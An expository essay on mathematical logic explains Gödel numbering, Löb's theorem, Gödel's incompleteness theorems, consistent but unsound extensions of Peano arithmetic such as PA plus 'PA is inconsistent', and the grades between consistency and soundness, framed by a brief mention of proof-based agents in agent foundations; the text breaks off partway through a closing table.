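# Consistent but unsound theories and agents that act at nonstandard times

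## Proof and truth in arithmetic

In mathematical logic, a formal theory is a set of axioms in a precisely defined language, together with every sentence that follows from those axioms by fixed rules. Some theories of the natural numbers are free of contradiction but still prove false statements about 0, 1, 2 and the rest. Logicians have studied such theories since the 1930s. They also turn up in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents. Researchers there asked whether an agent that acts on proofs can trust the proofs of a successor it builds, and in one family of answers the promised action may happen only at a time that no clock ever reaches. A few results about arithmetic that Kurt Gödel and others proved between 1929 and 1955 help explain how this can happen.

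### Peano arithmetic and the standard model

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. "First-order" means that the words "every" and "some" range over numbers only, never over sets of numbers. The language of PA has a symbol for zero, a prime mark for "the next number" (so 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2), symbols for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. Its axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists them, come to this:

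- Zero is not the next number after anything, different numbers have different next numbers, and every number except zero comes next after some number.
- x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′.
- x × 0 = 0, and x × y′ = (x × y) + x.
- Induction: if 0 has a property φ, and x′ has φ whenever x has it, then every number has φ.

Induction is a template that gives one axiom for each formula φ, so PA has infinitely many axioms. A program can still list them all, which makes PA a computably axiomatized theory. ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, is also computably axiomatized, and mathematicians can carry out nearly all of ordinary mathematics in it.

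A proof in a theory T is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom of T or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. A sentence is provable in T if it is the last sentence of such a proof. These definitions don't refer to what the symbols mean, so a machine could check a proof without interpreting them.

An arithmetical sentence is true when it holds in the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers with their usual addition and multiplication. The axioms of PA hold there and the rules of logic lead from truths only to truths, so whatever PA proves is true. But PA does not prove every truth. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, shows that any consistent, computably axiomatized theory with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentence neither proved nor refuted. Either that sentence or its negation is true,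 so the theory fails to prove some truth. Therefore no program can list axioms that imply all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods. "Unprovable" here means unprovable in a particular theory, since any sentence is provable in a theory that has it as an axiom.

### Proofs as numbers

Gödel's method was to make arithmetic a language for talking about proofs. Panu Raatikainen works through an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*. Give each symbol a number: 1 for "0", 2 for the prime mark, 5 for "=". The expression "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. To pack the sequence into one number, use its members as exponents of the successive primes 2, 3 and 5:

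2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

Every number factors into primes in only one way, so the coding can be reversed. The number 18 is 2¹ × 3², so it codes the sequence 1, 2, which stands for the expression 0′. A proof is a sequence of sentences, and each sentence now has a code, so the same method turns a whole proof into a single, very large number. Any scheme works as long as a program can code and decode expressions and proofs.

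A mechanical procedure can check whether a given number codes a proof in T of a given sentence, and a formula in the language of arithmetic can express any mechanical check on numbers. So there is a formula Prf_T(x, y) that holds exactly when x codes a proof in T of the sentence with code y. "T proves φ" then becomes the arithmetical sentence "there is a number x such that Prf_T(x, the code of φ)". In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so T is inconsistent exactly when it proves 0 = 1. The arithmetical sentence Con(T), "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T", therefore expresses the consistency of T. Read literally, Con(T) is about only numbers, addition and multiplication.

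### Claims that a program can test

Suppose a house alarm keeps an endless log with one entry per minute, numbered from 0. "The alarm never sounds" is a Π1 claim, meaning a claim that every number passes a test that a program can carry out. In this case, the program looks up the entry with that number and checks that the alarm was silent. "The alarm eventually sounds" is a Σ1 claim, meaning a claim that some number passes such a test. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Π1. "The equation x² + y² = 2 has a solution" is Σ1, because a single number can code the pair x, y. The negation of a Π1 claim is Σ1, and vice versa. "T proves φ" is Σ1, since it means that a number with a checkable property exists, and Con(T) is Π1.

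Two further classes use two quantifiers. A Π2 claim has the form "for every x there is a y such that the pair passes the test", as in "however long you wait, the alarm will sound again". A Σ2 claim has the form "there is an x such that for every y the pair passes the test", as in "from some minute on, the alarm is silent for good". Adding more alternating quantifiers gives Π3, Σ3 and so on, and logicians call all these classes together the arithmetical hierarchy.

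Σ1 claims have a special property: PA proves every one that is true. If such a claim is true, some ordinary number passes the test, and that number is a witness. To get a proof in PA, one writes out the test on the witness line by line. For x² + y² = 2 the witness is x = y = 1, and the axioms for addition and multiplication yield everything required:

0′ × 0′ = (0′ × 0) + 0′ = 0 + 0′ = (0 + 0)′ = 0′, and 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ = 0″.

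From 1² + 1² = 2, logic gives "there are x and y with x² + y² = 2". A more complicated test may contain a clause such as "every number up to k has φ". The Open Logic Project's *sigma1 completeness* shows that such a clause is provably equivalent to the finite list "0 has φ, and 1 has φ, and so on up to k". Every such test therefore breaks down into finitely many calculations. None of this uses induction, so Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory consisting of the axioms of PA without induction, already proves every true Σ1 claim.

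The same reasoning shows that PA refutes every false Π1 claim, because a counterexample to the claim is a witness for its negation. PA is not guaranteed to prove every true Π1 claim. One can check any number of entries in the alarm log and find silence each time, but a proof is finite and has to cover all the minutes at once. PA may not have a general argument that does so.

PA can prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself, and Goodstein's theorem is an example. To form a Goodstein sequence, we write a number in powers of 2, with the exponents in powers of 2 as well, then replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. We write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 by 4, subtract 1, and carry on. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it takes a number of steps that has more than a hundred million digits. In 1944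 Reuben Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0, which is a Π2 claim. For each particular starting number, "this sequence reaches 0" is a true Σ1 claim, so PA proves it, even if the proof by direct calculation is too long to write down. But in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove the general statement.

### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

Let T be PA or any computably axiomatized theory that adds axioms to it. One might expect T to prove, for every sentence φ, "if T proves φ, then φ". Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 rules this out for any consistent T:

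**Löb's theorem.** If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves φ also proves any "if … then φ". So T proves these conditionals for exactly the sentences that it proves anyway. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he announced in his 1931 paper, is the best-known consequence:

**Gödel's second theorem.** If T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).

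The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □, where □φ is the arithmetical sentence "T proves φ". The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* traces these facts to Hilbert and Bernays in 1939 and to Löb, who later streamlined them.

(a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. This follows from the witness argument, because □φ is then a true Σ1 claim and the code of the proof is its witness.

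(b) T proves "if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ". Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding the line ψ gives a proof of ψ.

(c) T proves "if □φ, then □□φ". This is fact (a) stated as a theorem inside T. Writing out the proof takes about a dozen tedious pages.

The proof also needs the diagonal lemma, which says that for any formula about codes of sentences, there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to the formula applied to S's own code. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

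1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (□S → φ).
2. Apply (a) to the left-to-right half of this equivalence, then (b) twice. T proves □S → (□□S → □φ).
3. By (c), T proves □S → □□S. Together with step 2, this means that T proves □S → □φ.
4. By the supposition, T proves □φ → φ, so T proves □S → φ.
5. But □S → φ is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1, so T proves S.
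6. By (a), T proves □S.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves φ.

Löb's proof has the same structure as Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then, by what S states, Santa Claus exists. This proves that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. The paradox relies on inferring S from "S is true". Arithmetic does not in general allow the corresponding inference from "T proves φ" to φ. Löb's proof needs that inference only in step 4, for the single sentence φ, and there the supposition provides it.

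Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0 = 1. Suppose T proves Con(T), which is the sentence "not □(0 = 1)". A false antecedent makes any conditional true, so T also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. T then proves 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem, so T is inconsistent.

An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a proof of Con(T) inside T would never have reassured a doubter. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem did damage David Hilbert's programme, which aimed to establish the consistency of strong theories such as ZFC using only a much weaker one. If ZFC cannot prove Con(ZFC), no weaker theory can. People may still have excellent grounds for believing a theory consistent, and Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 using an induction principle that goes beyond PA.

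The theorem also depends on how one writes "T proves φ" in arithmetic. Rosser's version is "there is a proof of φ, and no proof of its negation has a smaller code". For a consistent theory, this picks out the same sentences as ordinary provability. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory can prove its own "consistency" if that is written with Rosser's version. Con(T) therefore has to be the ordinary sentence that there is no proof of 0 = 1 in T.

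### Models, consistency and soundness

A model of a theory is any collection of objects, with operations that serve as "next number", addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are one model of PA, and there are others. Gödel's completeness theorem, from his 1929 doctoral dissertation, connects models to proofs.

**Completeness theorem.** A theory is consistent exactly when it has a model.

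By Gödel's completeness theorem, a first-order theory is consistent if and only if it has a model. A theory with a model is consistent because everything it proves holds in that model, and no contradiction holds in any model. The harder direction is that if no finite derivation from the axioms ends in a contradiction, then some structure satisfies all the axioms. The theorem does not conflict with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Completeness here means that the rules of logic suffice to derive everything that holds in all models of the axioms, whereas the incompleteness theorems concern theories that fail to settle some sentence.

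To show that T does not prove φ, it is enough to find one model of T in which φ is false. Conversely, if T does not prove φ, then T together with "not φ" is consistent, so such a model exists by the completeness theorem.

A theory is **consistent** when it proves no contradiction, which by the completeness theorem means that its axioms hold in some model. A theory is **sound** when every arithmetical sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. For a theory in the language of arithmetic, this means that its axioms hold in the standard model. Consistency concerns only derivations, and a single arithmetical sentence, Con(T), expresses it. No arithmetical sentence expresses soundness because, as Alfred Tarski showed, no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetical sentences. Every sound theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory would prove the false sentence 0 =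 1, but a consistent theory need not be sound.

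## A consistent theory with a false theorem

Gödel's second theorem gives a simple way to build a theory that is consistent but not sound. Let S be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the negation of Con(PA). This axiom is the Σ1 claim that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The axioms of PA hold in the standard model, so PA is consistent, no such number exists, and the new axiom is false.

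### Why S is consistent

Suppose S proved 0 = 1. We can move the new axiom, that PA is inconsistent, into the "if" part of a conditional, so PA alone would prove "if PA is inconsistent, then 0 = 1". PA refutes 0 = 1, so PA would prove Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, PA would then be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, S is consistent too.

We can formalize this whole argument in PA, including the proof of Gödel's theorem, as reasoning about codes of proofs. PA therefore proves "if Con(PA), then Con(S)", which Feferman's theorem below relies on.

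### What S proves

S proves everything that PA proves, and all of that is true. It also proves sentences of these kinds:

- "PA is inconsistent." This is the new axiom.
- "S is inconsistent." Every axiom of PA is also an axiom of S, so a proof of 0 = 1 in PA is a proof of 0 = 1 in S. PA proves this fact about the two theories, and S adds that such a proof exists.
- "S proves φ", for every sentence φ. Anything follows from 0 = 1, and PA proves that it does.
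- "The number n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", for each ordinary number n. These sentences are true, and PA proves each of them by checking the one number that it mentions.

S proves that every sentence has a proof in S, but S does not prove every sentence, because it is consistent. S proves both "PA proves Goodstein's theorem" and "PA refutes Goodstein's theorem", and both are false. S also proves "S proves 0 = 1" but does not prove 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, S does not prove the conditional "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which it would need to derive 0 = 1 from "S proves 0 = 1".

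The sentences about particular numbers look harder to reconcile with the new axiom. Suppose the house alarm now runs a program that checks at minute n whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and sounds if so. The alarm never sounds. S proves that it eventually sounds, but for each ordinary minute, S also proves that the alarm is silent at that minute. Logicians call such a theory omega-inconsistent. An agent that reasoned in S would wait for the alarm for ever.

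No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and can use the silence of only finitely many particular minutes, which is compatible with an alarm at some later one. Induction does not produce a contradiction either. To prove by induction that the alarm is always silent, S would need to prove that every silent minute is followed by another silent minute. S refutes this, because induction in PA implies that if the alarm ever sounds, there is a first minute at which it does, and the minute before that one is silent. S therefore proves that a first alarm exists and, for each ordinary n, that it comes after minute n. In any model of S, the time of the first alarm is an element larger than every ordinary number.

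The supposed contradiction is just as hard to identify if we look at axioms instead of codes. Solomon Feferman's *My route to arithmetization*, an account of his work on these questions in the 1950s, cites a theorem that Andrzej Mostowski published in 1952. It implies that any consistent theory that adds axioms to PA, in the same language, proves the consistency of each finite part of itself. S is such a theory, so for each finite list of its axioms that we can write down, S proves that the list is consistent. But S also proves that S is inconsistent. Since every proof uses only finitely many axioms, S proves that some finite list of its axioms leads to a contradiction, but that list cannot be one that we can write down.

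### Why the false theorem has to claim that something exists

S could not have gone wrong with a false Π1 claim, because of the following equivalence.

**Consistency and Π1 claims.** A theory that extends PA is consistent exactly when it proves no false Π1 claim.

PA refutes every false Π1 claim, so a theory that extends PA and proves such a claim is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including false Π1 claims. The argument only requires that the theory prove every true Σ1 claim. *Inconsistency of P* (Eskew, 2011) quotes a 2011 mailing-list exchange in which Panu Raatikainen stated the equivalence for all such theories.

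So every Π1 theorem of S is true. If S proved Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture would be true, even though S also proves that PA is inconsistent. A false theorem of S must involve the existence of something, rather than only the claim that all numbers pass some checkable test. The new axiom is the simplest possible kind of false theorem, since it claims only that a number with a checkable property exists.

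S's false theorem can also be about an equation rather than about proofs. Feferman mentions that, since the work on Hilbert's tenth problem, logicians can write any Σ1 claim in a purely existential form. Such a claim states that a certain polynomial equation has a solution in the natural numbers. So S proves that some equation, of the same kind as x² + y² = 2 but much longer, has a solution although it has none. S also proves, for each choice of ordinary numbers, that those numbers do not solve it.

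No finite computation can expose the error. If a theory proves a false Π1 claim, a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a counterexample, but a false Σ1 claim has no counterexample to find. A search for a witness goes on forever, and however many numbers fail, the search never rules out a later witness. A search would settle the matter if S proved an upper limit, such as "some number below a trillion codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". But S proves no such limit, because PA could refute the limited claim by checking finitely many numbers, and S would then be inconsistent. Searching for a contradiction among the theorems of S would also fail, because S is consistent. The reason to reject the new axiom comes from an argument that PA is consistent, such as Gentzen's proof or the fact that the axioms of PA hold in the standard model.

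### Kreisel's conservation theorem

All the Π1 theorems of S are true, and Georg Kreisel showed that PA proves all of them too. *A variety of partially conservative sentences* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2024) credits the result to a paper he published in 1962, and *On Guaspari's problem about partially conservative sentences* (Kurahashi, Okawa, Shavrukov and colleagues, 2019) also attributes it to him.

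**Kreisel's theorem.** If S proves a Π1 claim, PA already proves it.

The proof combines Löb's theorem with the fact that, for every Σ1 claim σ, PA proves "if σ, then □σ", where □σ is the sentence "PA proves σ". This holds because PA can formalize the argument that it proves every true Σ1 claim. Fact (c) in the proof of Löb's theorem is the special case where σ has the form □φ.

Let π be a Π1 claim that S proves. By the deduction theorem, PA proves □(0 = 1) → π.

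1. The negation of π is a Σ1 claim, so PA proves "if not π, then □(not π)".
2. Reason in PA, and assume both □π and not π. By step 1, □(not π) holds as well. Joining a proof of π to a proof of its negation gives a proof of 0 = 1, so □(0 = 1) holds.
3. Since PA proves □(0 = 1) → π, it follows that π holds, which contradicts the assumption. So PA proves □π → π.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves π.

Step 1 relies on π being Π1. If π were a Σ1 claim, its negation would be Π1, and PA does not prove every true Π1 claim.

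Kogure and Kurahashi describe the theorem as a strengthening of Gödel's second theorem, which follows from it. If PA proved Con(PA), S would be inconsistent and would prove 0 = 1. The sentence 0 = 1 counts as a Π1 claim because a program can check it outright, so by Kreisel's theorem PA would prove it too.

The theorem implies that the false axiom adds no Π1 theorems to PA, so someone who saw only the Π1 theorems of S could not tell that anyone had added an axiom. The axiom does add infinitely many false Σ1 theorems, because S proves "PA proves φ" for every φ, including the infinitely many sentences that PA does not prove.

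By contrast, adding the true axiom Con(PA) to PA yields a new Π1 theorem, Con(PA) itself, but no new Σ1 theorems. The resulting theory is sound, so its Σ1 theorems are true, and PA already proves every true Σ1 claim. According to Kogure and Kurahashi, Craig Smoryński generalized this in 1980 by proving that adding Con(T) to a theory T yields no new Σ1 theorems exactly when T proves no false Σ1 claim. S is an extreme case where this condition fails, because S together with Con(S) is inconsistent and so proves every Σ1 claim.

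### Feferman's interpretation

In 1960 Feferman published a proof that PA can interpret S, which makes S look even more harmless. Joosten (2016), in *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic*, defines an interpretation as a translation from the language of one theory into the language of another, under which each axiom of the first theory becomes a theorem of the second. One formula specifies which objects the translated sentences are about, and other formulas replace the basic symbols. Coordinates give such a translation for plane geometry, replacing "point" with "pair of numbers" and "line" with a certain kind of equation. The translation would carry any contradiction in the first theory over to the second, so mathematicians use interpretations to show that the first theory is consistent if the second is.

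Feferman's theorem uses a version of the completeness theorem that applies inside arithmetic. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays showed in 1939 that formulas of arithmetic can describe a model of any consistent theory T with finitely many axioms. Hao Wang extended this to infinitely many axioms in 1951, and Feferman, who found Wang's statement too imprecise, gave an exact one. It follows that PA + Con(T) interprets T. The objects of the model are numbers, and formulas specify which numbers belong to it and which of them count as the "zero", the "next number", the "sum" and the "product".

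From this, Feferman's theorem follows by a short argument that he learned from Per Lindström. There are two cases.

- If Con(PA) holds, then Con(S) holds too, because PA proves "if Con(PA), then Con(S)". The formulas from the arithmetical completeness theorem then describe a model of S.
- If Con(PA) fails, then the new axiom of S is simply true of the numbers as they are. The translation can leave every sentence unchanged.

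PA can't prove which case holds, but a single formula can cover both. The translated sentences are about the objects x such that either Con(PA) holds and x belongs to the described model, or Con(PA) fails and x is any number. The formulas for addition and the other symbols combine the cases in the same way. PA proves that in either case all the axioms of S are true under the translation.

Feferman's original proof was less direct. He defined the axioms of PA by an unusual formula, which picks out the longest consistent initial part of the list of axioms. Since PA is consistent, this is the whole list. PA also proves that the axioms picked out by this formula are consistent. As with Rosser's version of provability, two formulas can be true of the same sentences while PA proves different things about them. Feferman then used his formula to build the interpretation.

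The interpretation does not lead PA to prove its own inconsistency, because the translated axiom, though a theorem of PA and therefore true, is about the "numbers" of the described structure. Since Con(PA) is true, that structure is the model from the first case, where some object satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA" without coding an actual proof. Kreisel's theorem shows that the false axiom adds nothing to what PA proves about all numbers. Feferman's theorem shows that every theorem of S, including the false ones, is true when read as a statement about a different structure that PA can define.

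These two results are closely related. Joosten discusses the Orey–Hájek characterization, by which, under certain conditions, one theory interprets another exactly when it proves all of the other's Π1 theorems. PA and its extensions in the same language satisfy those conditions because they prove the consistency of each of their finite parts.

### Other theories, including ZFC

The same arguments work for any consistent, computably axiomatized theory T that extends PA. Let T* be T plus the axiom "T is inconsistent". T* is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem, and it proves its own inconsistency. Every Π1 theorem of T* is already a theorem of T, and T interprets T*. The new axiom is false because T is consistent, even if T is unsound. For example, if T is PA + Con(PA), then T* proves that PA is consistent and that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent. If T is S, the new axiom adds nothing, since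 S already proves it.

The axioms of ZFC are about sets, but ZFC can represent the natural numbers as particular sets and prove the translated axioms of PA. It can therefore express Con(ZFC), which is a Π1 claim about numbers, and the same construction gives a theory ZFC* with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". In lecture slides on Gödel's second theorem, Albert Visser states Feferman's theorem for any theory that interprets a basic arithmetic, which includes ZFC. He leaves deriving Gödel's theorem from it as an exercise. The solution is that if a theory proved its own consistency, adding the axiom that it is inconsistent would produce a contradiction, and the original theory could interpret the resulting theory only if it were inconsistent too.

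ZFC* proves every theorem that mathematicians have derived from ZFC, including Goodstein's theorem and Con(PA). It is therefore right about the consistency of PA, where S is wrong, but wrong about the consistency of ZFC. This assumes that ZFC is consistent, which is a more substantial assumption than the consistency of PA. If ZFC were inconsistent, the added axiom would be true and ZFC* would be inconsistent too. If ZFC is consistent, then ZFC* is also consistent, its added axiom is false, and every Π1 sentence provable in ZFC* is already provable in ZFC.

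## Omega-consistency and the grades between consistency and soundness

S proves that the house alarm eventually sounds, but for each ordinary minute it also proves that the alarm is silent at that minute. In his 1931 paper on incompleteness, Gödel defined omega-consistency, which rules out this combination.

A theory T is omega-consistent when there is no formula φ(x) such that T proves "some number has φ" and also proves "0 does not have φ", "1 does not have φ", and so on for every ordinary number.

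Here φ can be any formula of arithmetic, not only one that a program can check for each number. Every omega-consistent theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence.

### Gödel's assumption and Rosser's sentence

Gödel wanted a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes, where T is a computably axiomatized theory extending PA. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ not □G, where □G is the Σ1 claim "T proves G".

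- If T is consistent, it does not prove G. Suppose it did. Then □G would be a true Σ1 claim, so T would prove it. But T would also prove "not □G", which follows from G, so T would be inconsistent.
- If T is omega-consistent, it does not refute G. Suppose it did. Then T would prove □G, which states that some number codes a proof of G. Since T is consistent, it does not prove G, so no ordinary number codes such a proof. T can check each number in turn, so it would prove that 0 does not code a proof of G, that 1 does not, and so on. T would then be omega-inconsistent.

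A consistent theory can refute its own Gödel sentence G. S does so because it proves "S proves φ" for every sentence φ, including G.

In his introduction, Gödel sketched the argument for systems whose theorems are all true. He then said that the full proof would replace this assumption with "a purely formal and much weaker one", namely omega-consistency. According to *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (Lajevardi and Salehi 2023), he seems to have introduced omega-consistency only because he could not otherwise show that T does not refute G.

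Gödel could have assumed less than omega-consistency. A program can check whether a number codes a proof of G, so the argument that T does not refute G only needs 1-consistency, which means that T proves no false Σ1 sentence. Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, points out that Gödel mentioned another sufficient condition on the last page of his own paper, that T + Con(T) is consistent. This condition is also necessary, because T proves that G is equivalent to Con(T) and so refutes G exactly when it refutes Con(T).

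In 1936 Rosser removed the assumption of omega-consistency from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem by using a different sentence, R. T proves that R is equivalent to "for every proof of R in T, there is a proof of not-R with a smaller code". If T is consistent, it proves neither R nor not-R.

1. If T proved R, some number n would code the proof, and no smaller number would code a proof of not-R. T could verify this by checking the numbers below n. But then T would refute R, which is impossible.
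2. If T refuted R, some number m would code the refutation, and no number up to m would code a proof of R. T could verify this too, so it would prove that any proof of R has a code larger than m. The refutation coded by m would then be the smaller one that R requires, so T would prove R, which is also impossible.

Gödel's argument has to deal with a claim that some number, out of infinitely many, codes a proof. Rosser's sentence R compares the codes of two proofs, so finitely many checks are enough in each case. Craig Smoryński called omega-consistency "pointless" in 1985, and Salehi agrees that logicians could dismiss it. That is fair for proving incompleteness, but omega-consistency still distinguishes theories by what they can get wrong.

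### Four grades

For theories that extend PA, the four main grades are in this order:

sound ⇒ omega-consistent ⇒ 1-consistent ⇒ consistent.

- **Sound implies omega-consistent.** If a sound theory proves "some number has φ", then some ordinary number n has φ. The theory cannot prove "n does not have φ", because that is false.
- **Omega-consistent implies 1-consistent.** Suppose T proves a false Σ1 claim, "some number passes the test". Every ordinary number fails the test, and T proves each failure by carrying out the test, so T is omega-inconsistent.
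- **1-consistent implies consistent.** An inconsistent theory proves everything, including false Σ1 claims.

A consistent theory proves no false Π1 claims, and a 1-consistent theory proves no false Π2 claims. Suppose T proves the false claim "for every x there is a y such that the pair passes the test". Then for some ordinary number k, no y passes with k. T proves the instance "there is a y that passes with k", which is a false Σ1 claim, so T is not 1-consistent. Goodstein's theorem is a Π2 claim, so no 1-consistent theory could prove it if it were false.

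Omega-consistency also rules out proofs of false Π3 claims. Suppose T proves "for every x there is a y such that for every z the triple (x, y, z) passes the test", and k is a counterexample. T proves that there is a y such that (k, y, z) passes for every z. But for each ordinary number n, there is a z such that (k, n, z) fails. That is a true Σ1 claim, so T proves it. T therefore proves that some y has a property and also proves, for each ordinary number n, that n lacks it, which makes T omega-inconsistent.

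### A theory for each gap

None of the three implications reverses. In each case, adding to PA the false axiom that PA lacks the weaker of the two grades gives a counterexample.

**Consistent but not 1-consistent.** S, which is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", is consistent and proves a false Σ1 claim.

Let U be PA plus the axiom "PA proves a false Σ1 claim". The axiom is false because PA is sound. U is 1-consistent but not omega-consistent. To see that it is 1-consistent, suppose that U proves a false Σ1 claim σ.

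1. Then PA + not-σ proves the negation of U's new axiom, which is that PA proves no false Σ1 claim.
2. Reason in PA + not-σ. If this theory were inconsistent, PA would prove σ, which is false, and that contradicts step 1. So PA + not-σ proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + not-σ is inconsistent. But not-σ is true, so PA + not-σ is sound, which is a contradiction.

U is omega-inconsistent. Call a number bad if it codes a proof in PA of a false Σ1 claim. The new axiom states that some number is bad. For any ordinary number n that does not code a proof of a Σ1 claim, PA can verify this and so proves that n is not bad. If n does code such a proof, PA proves the claim itself, and so again proves that n is not bad. Therefore U proves that some number is bad and also proves, for each ordinary n, that n is not bad.

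This does not violate 1-consistency, because no program can test whether a number is bad. A program might have to search forever to confirm that a Σ1 claim is false. *Doubly partially conservative sentences* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025) uses theories of this form to separate other, closely related grades.

**Omega-consistent but not sound.** Gödel gave a detailed proof that some consistent theories are omega-inconsistent. But Salehi observes that he never showed why omega-consistency is much weaker than soundness. As far as Salehi knows, the first proof in print that it is weaker appeared in 1955, when Kreisel reviewed a paper by Leon Henkin on omega-consistency. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence K such that PA proves

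K ↔ "PA + K is omega-inconsistent".

K states that PA + K is omega-inconsistent. If K were true, PA + K would be sound and therefore omega-consistent, so K would be false. Hence K is false, and PA + K is omega-consistent. It is also unsound, because it proves K.

K is a Σ3 claim, of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that the triple passes the test". For example, if houses are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each has an alarm, then "in some house, the alarm keeps sounding again and again for ever" is a Σ3 claim. Its negation, "in every house, the alarm eventually falls silent for good", is Π3. If an omega-consistent theory proves the Π3 claim, the claim is true, but the theory could prove the Σ3 claim even if it is false. An omega-consistent theory can't have a false theorem lower in the hierarchy than K, since Σ2 claims also count as Π3.

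PA + K is PA plus "PA is omega-inconsistent", as in the other two gaps. Salehi derives this from the following result.

**Adding true Σ3 claims.** If T is omega-consistent and σ is a true Σ3 claim, then T + σ is omega-consistent.

Write σ as "there is a u such that θ(u, y) for every y", where θ is Σ1, and choose an ordinary number u for which this holds. For each ordinary n, θ(u, n) is a true Σ1 claim, so T proves it. Now suppose that T + σ proves "some x has φ" but refutes φ for each ordinary number. Then T proves that some x satisfies

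not θ(u, x), or (θ(u, y) for every y, and x has φ).

If θ(u, y) fails for some y, that y satisfies the left-hand part. Otherwise σ holds, so some x satisfies φ. But T refutes the combined condition for each ordinary n, because T proves θ(u, n) and also proves that if θ(u, y) holds for every y, then n does not satisfy φ. So T itself would be omega-inconsistent.

PA can carry out this argument. If K holds, then PA + K is omega-inconsistent, and since K is then a true Σ3 claim, PA is already omega-inconsistent. Conversely, if PA is omega-inconsistent, then PA + K is too, so K holds. The omega-consistency of PA + K is thus a version of Gödel's second theorem that Rosser first proved in 1937.

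The theory PA + not-K is sound, so it is omega-consistent too. Two omega-consistent theories can therefore contradict each other, which two sound theories never do.

Lajevardi and Salehi use Kreisel's example to question an inference in Gödel's introduction. Gödel concluded "at once" that G is true because G is equivalent to its own unprovability and T does not prove G. This inference requires the equivalence to be true, not just provable in T. PA + K proves K, and therefore proves that K is equivalent to any trivial truth about K, such as "the code of K is equal to itself". K has that property but is false, so omega-consistency is not enough to validate arguments of this form in general. Lajevardi and Salehi add that it is enough when the sentence and the property are both Π1, as in Gödel's own case.

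### n-consistency

1-consistency generalizes to higher levels. A theory T is **n-consistent** if it proves no false Σn claim. *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) uses an equivalent definition, that T is consistent with each true Πn claim. If T proves a false Σn claim, it is inconsistent with that claim's negation, which is a true Πn claim. Conversely, if T is inconsistent with a true Πn claim, it proves that claim's negation, which is a false Σn claim. The argument about Π2 claims also carries over, so an n-consistent theory proves no false Π(n+1) claim. A theory is sound exactly when it is n-consistent for every n.

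Kreisel defined "n-consistency" differently, as omega-consistency with φ limited to Σn formulas. Salehi and Seraji (2015), in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, note that the two definitions are equivalent for n ≤ 2 but not for n ≥ 3. For example, PA + K is omega-consistent, so it meets Kreisel's condition for every n, but it proves a false Σ3 sentence.

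Omega-consistency implies 2-consistency but not 3-consistency. It is "much weaker" than soundness in that it does not rule out proofs of false claims that are Σ3 or more complex. No level of n-consistency implies omega-consistency, so a theory can be right about all claims up to the millionth level and still be omega-inconsistent. The argument about U, with Σn in place of Σ1, shows that PA plus "PA proves a false Σn claim" is n-consistent but omega-inconsistent. Salehi reaches the same conclusion with a different theory.

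### The grades as formulas

We can write each grade below soundness as an arithmetical sentence about T and determine its complexity from the order of the quantifiers.

- T is consistent: this is Con(T), which is Π1.
- T is 1-consistent: for every x and every Σ1 claim σ there is a y such that, if x codes a proof of σ in T, then y codes a proof of σ in Robinson arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic proves exactly the true Σ1 claims, so the last clause means that σ is true. This is Π2.
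- T is omega-consistent: for every x and every formula φ there is an n such that for every z, if x codes a proof in T of "some number has φ", then z does not code a proof in T of "n does not have φ". This is Π3.
- T is n-consistent: for every true Πn claim π, T + π is consistent. This is Π(n+1), because a Πn formula can define which Πn claims are true.

| Grade | False theorems it excludes | Complexity of the grade | A theory that stops there |
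|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Π1 | Π1 | PA + "PA is inconsistent" |
| 1-consistent | Σ1 and Π2 | Π2 | PA + "PA proves a false Σ1 claim" |
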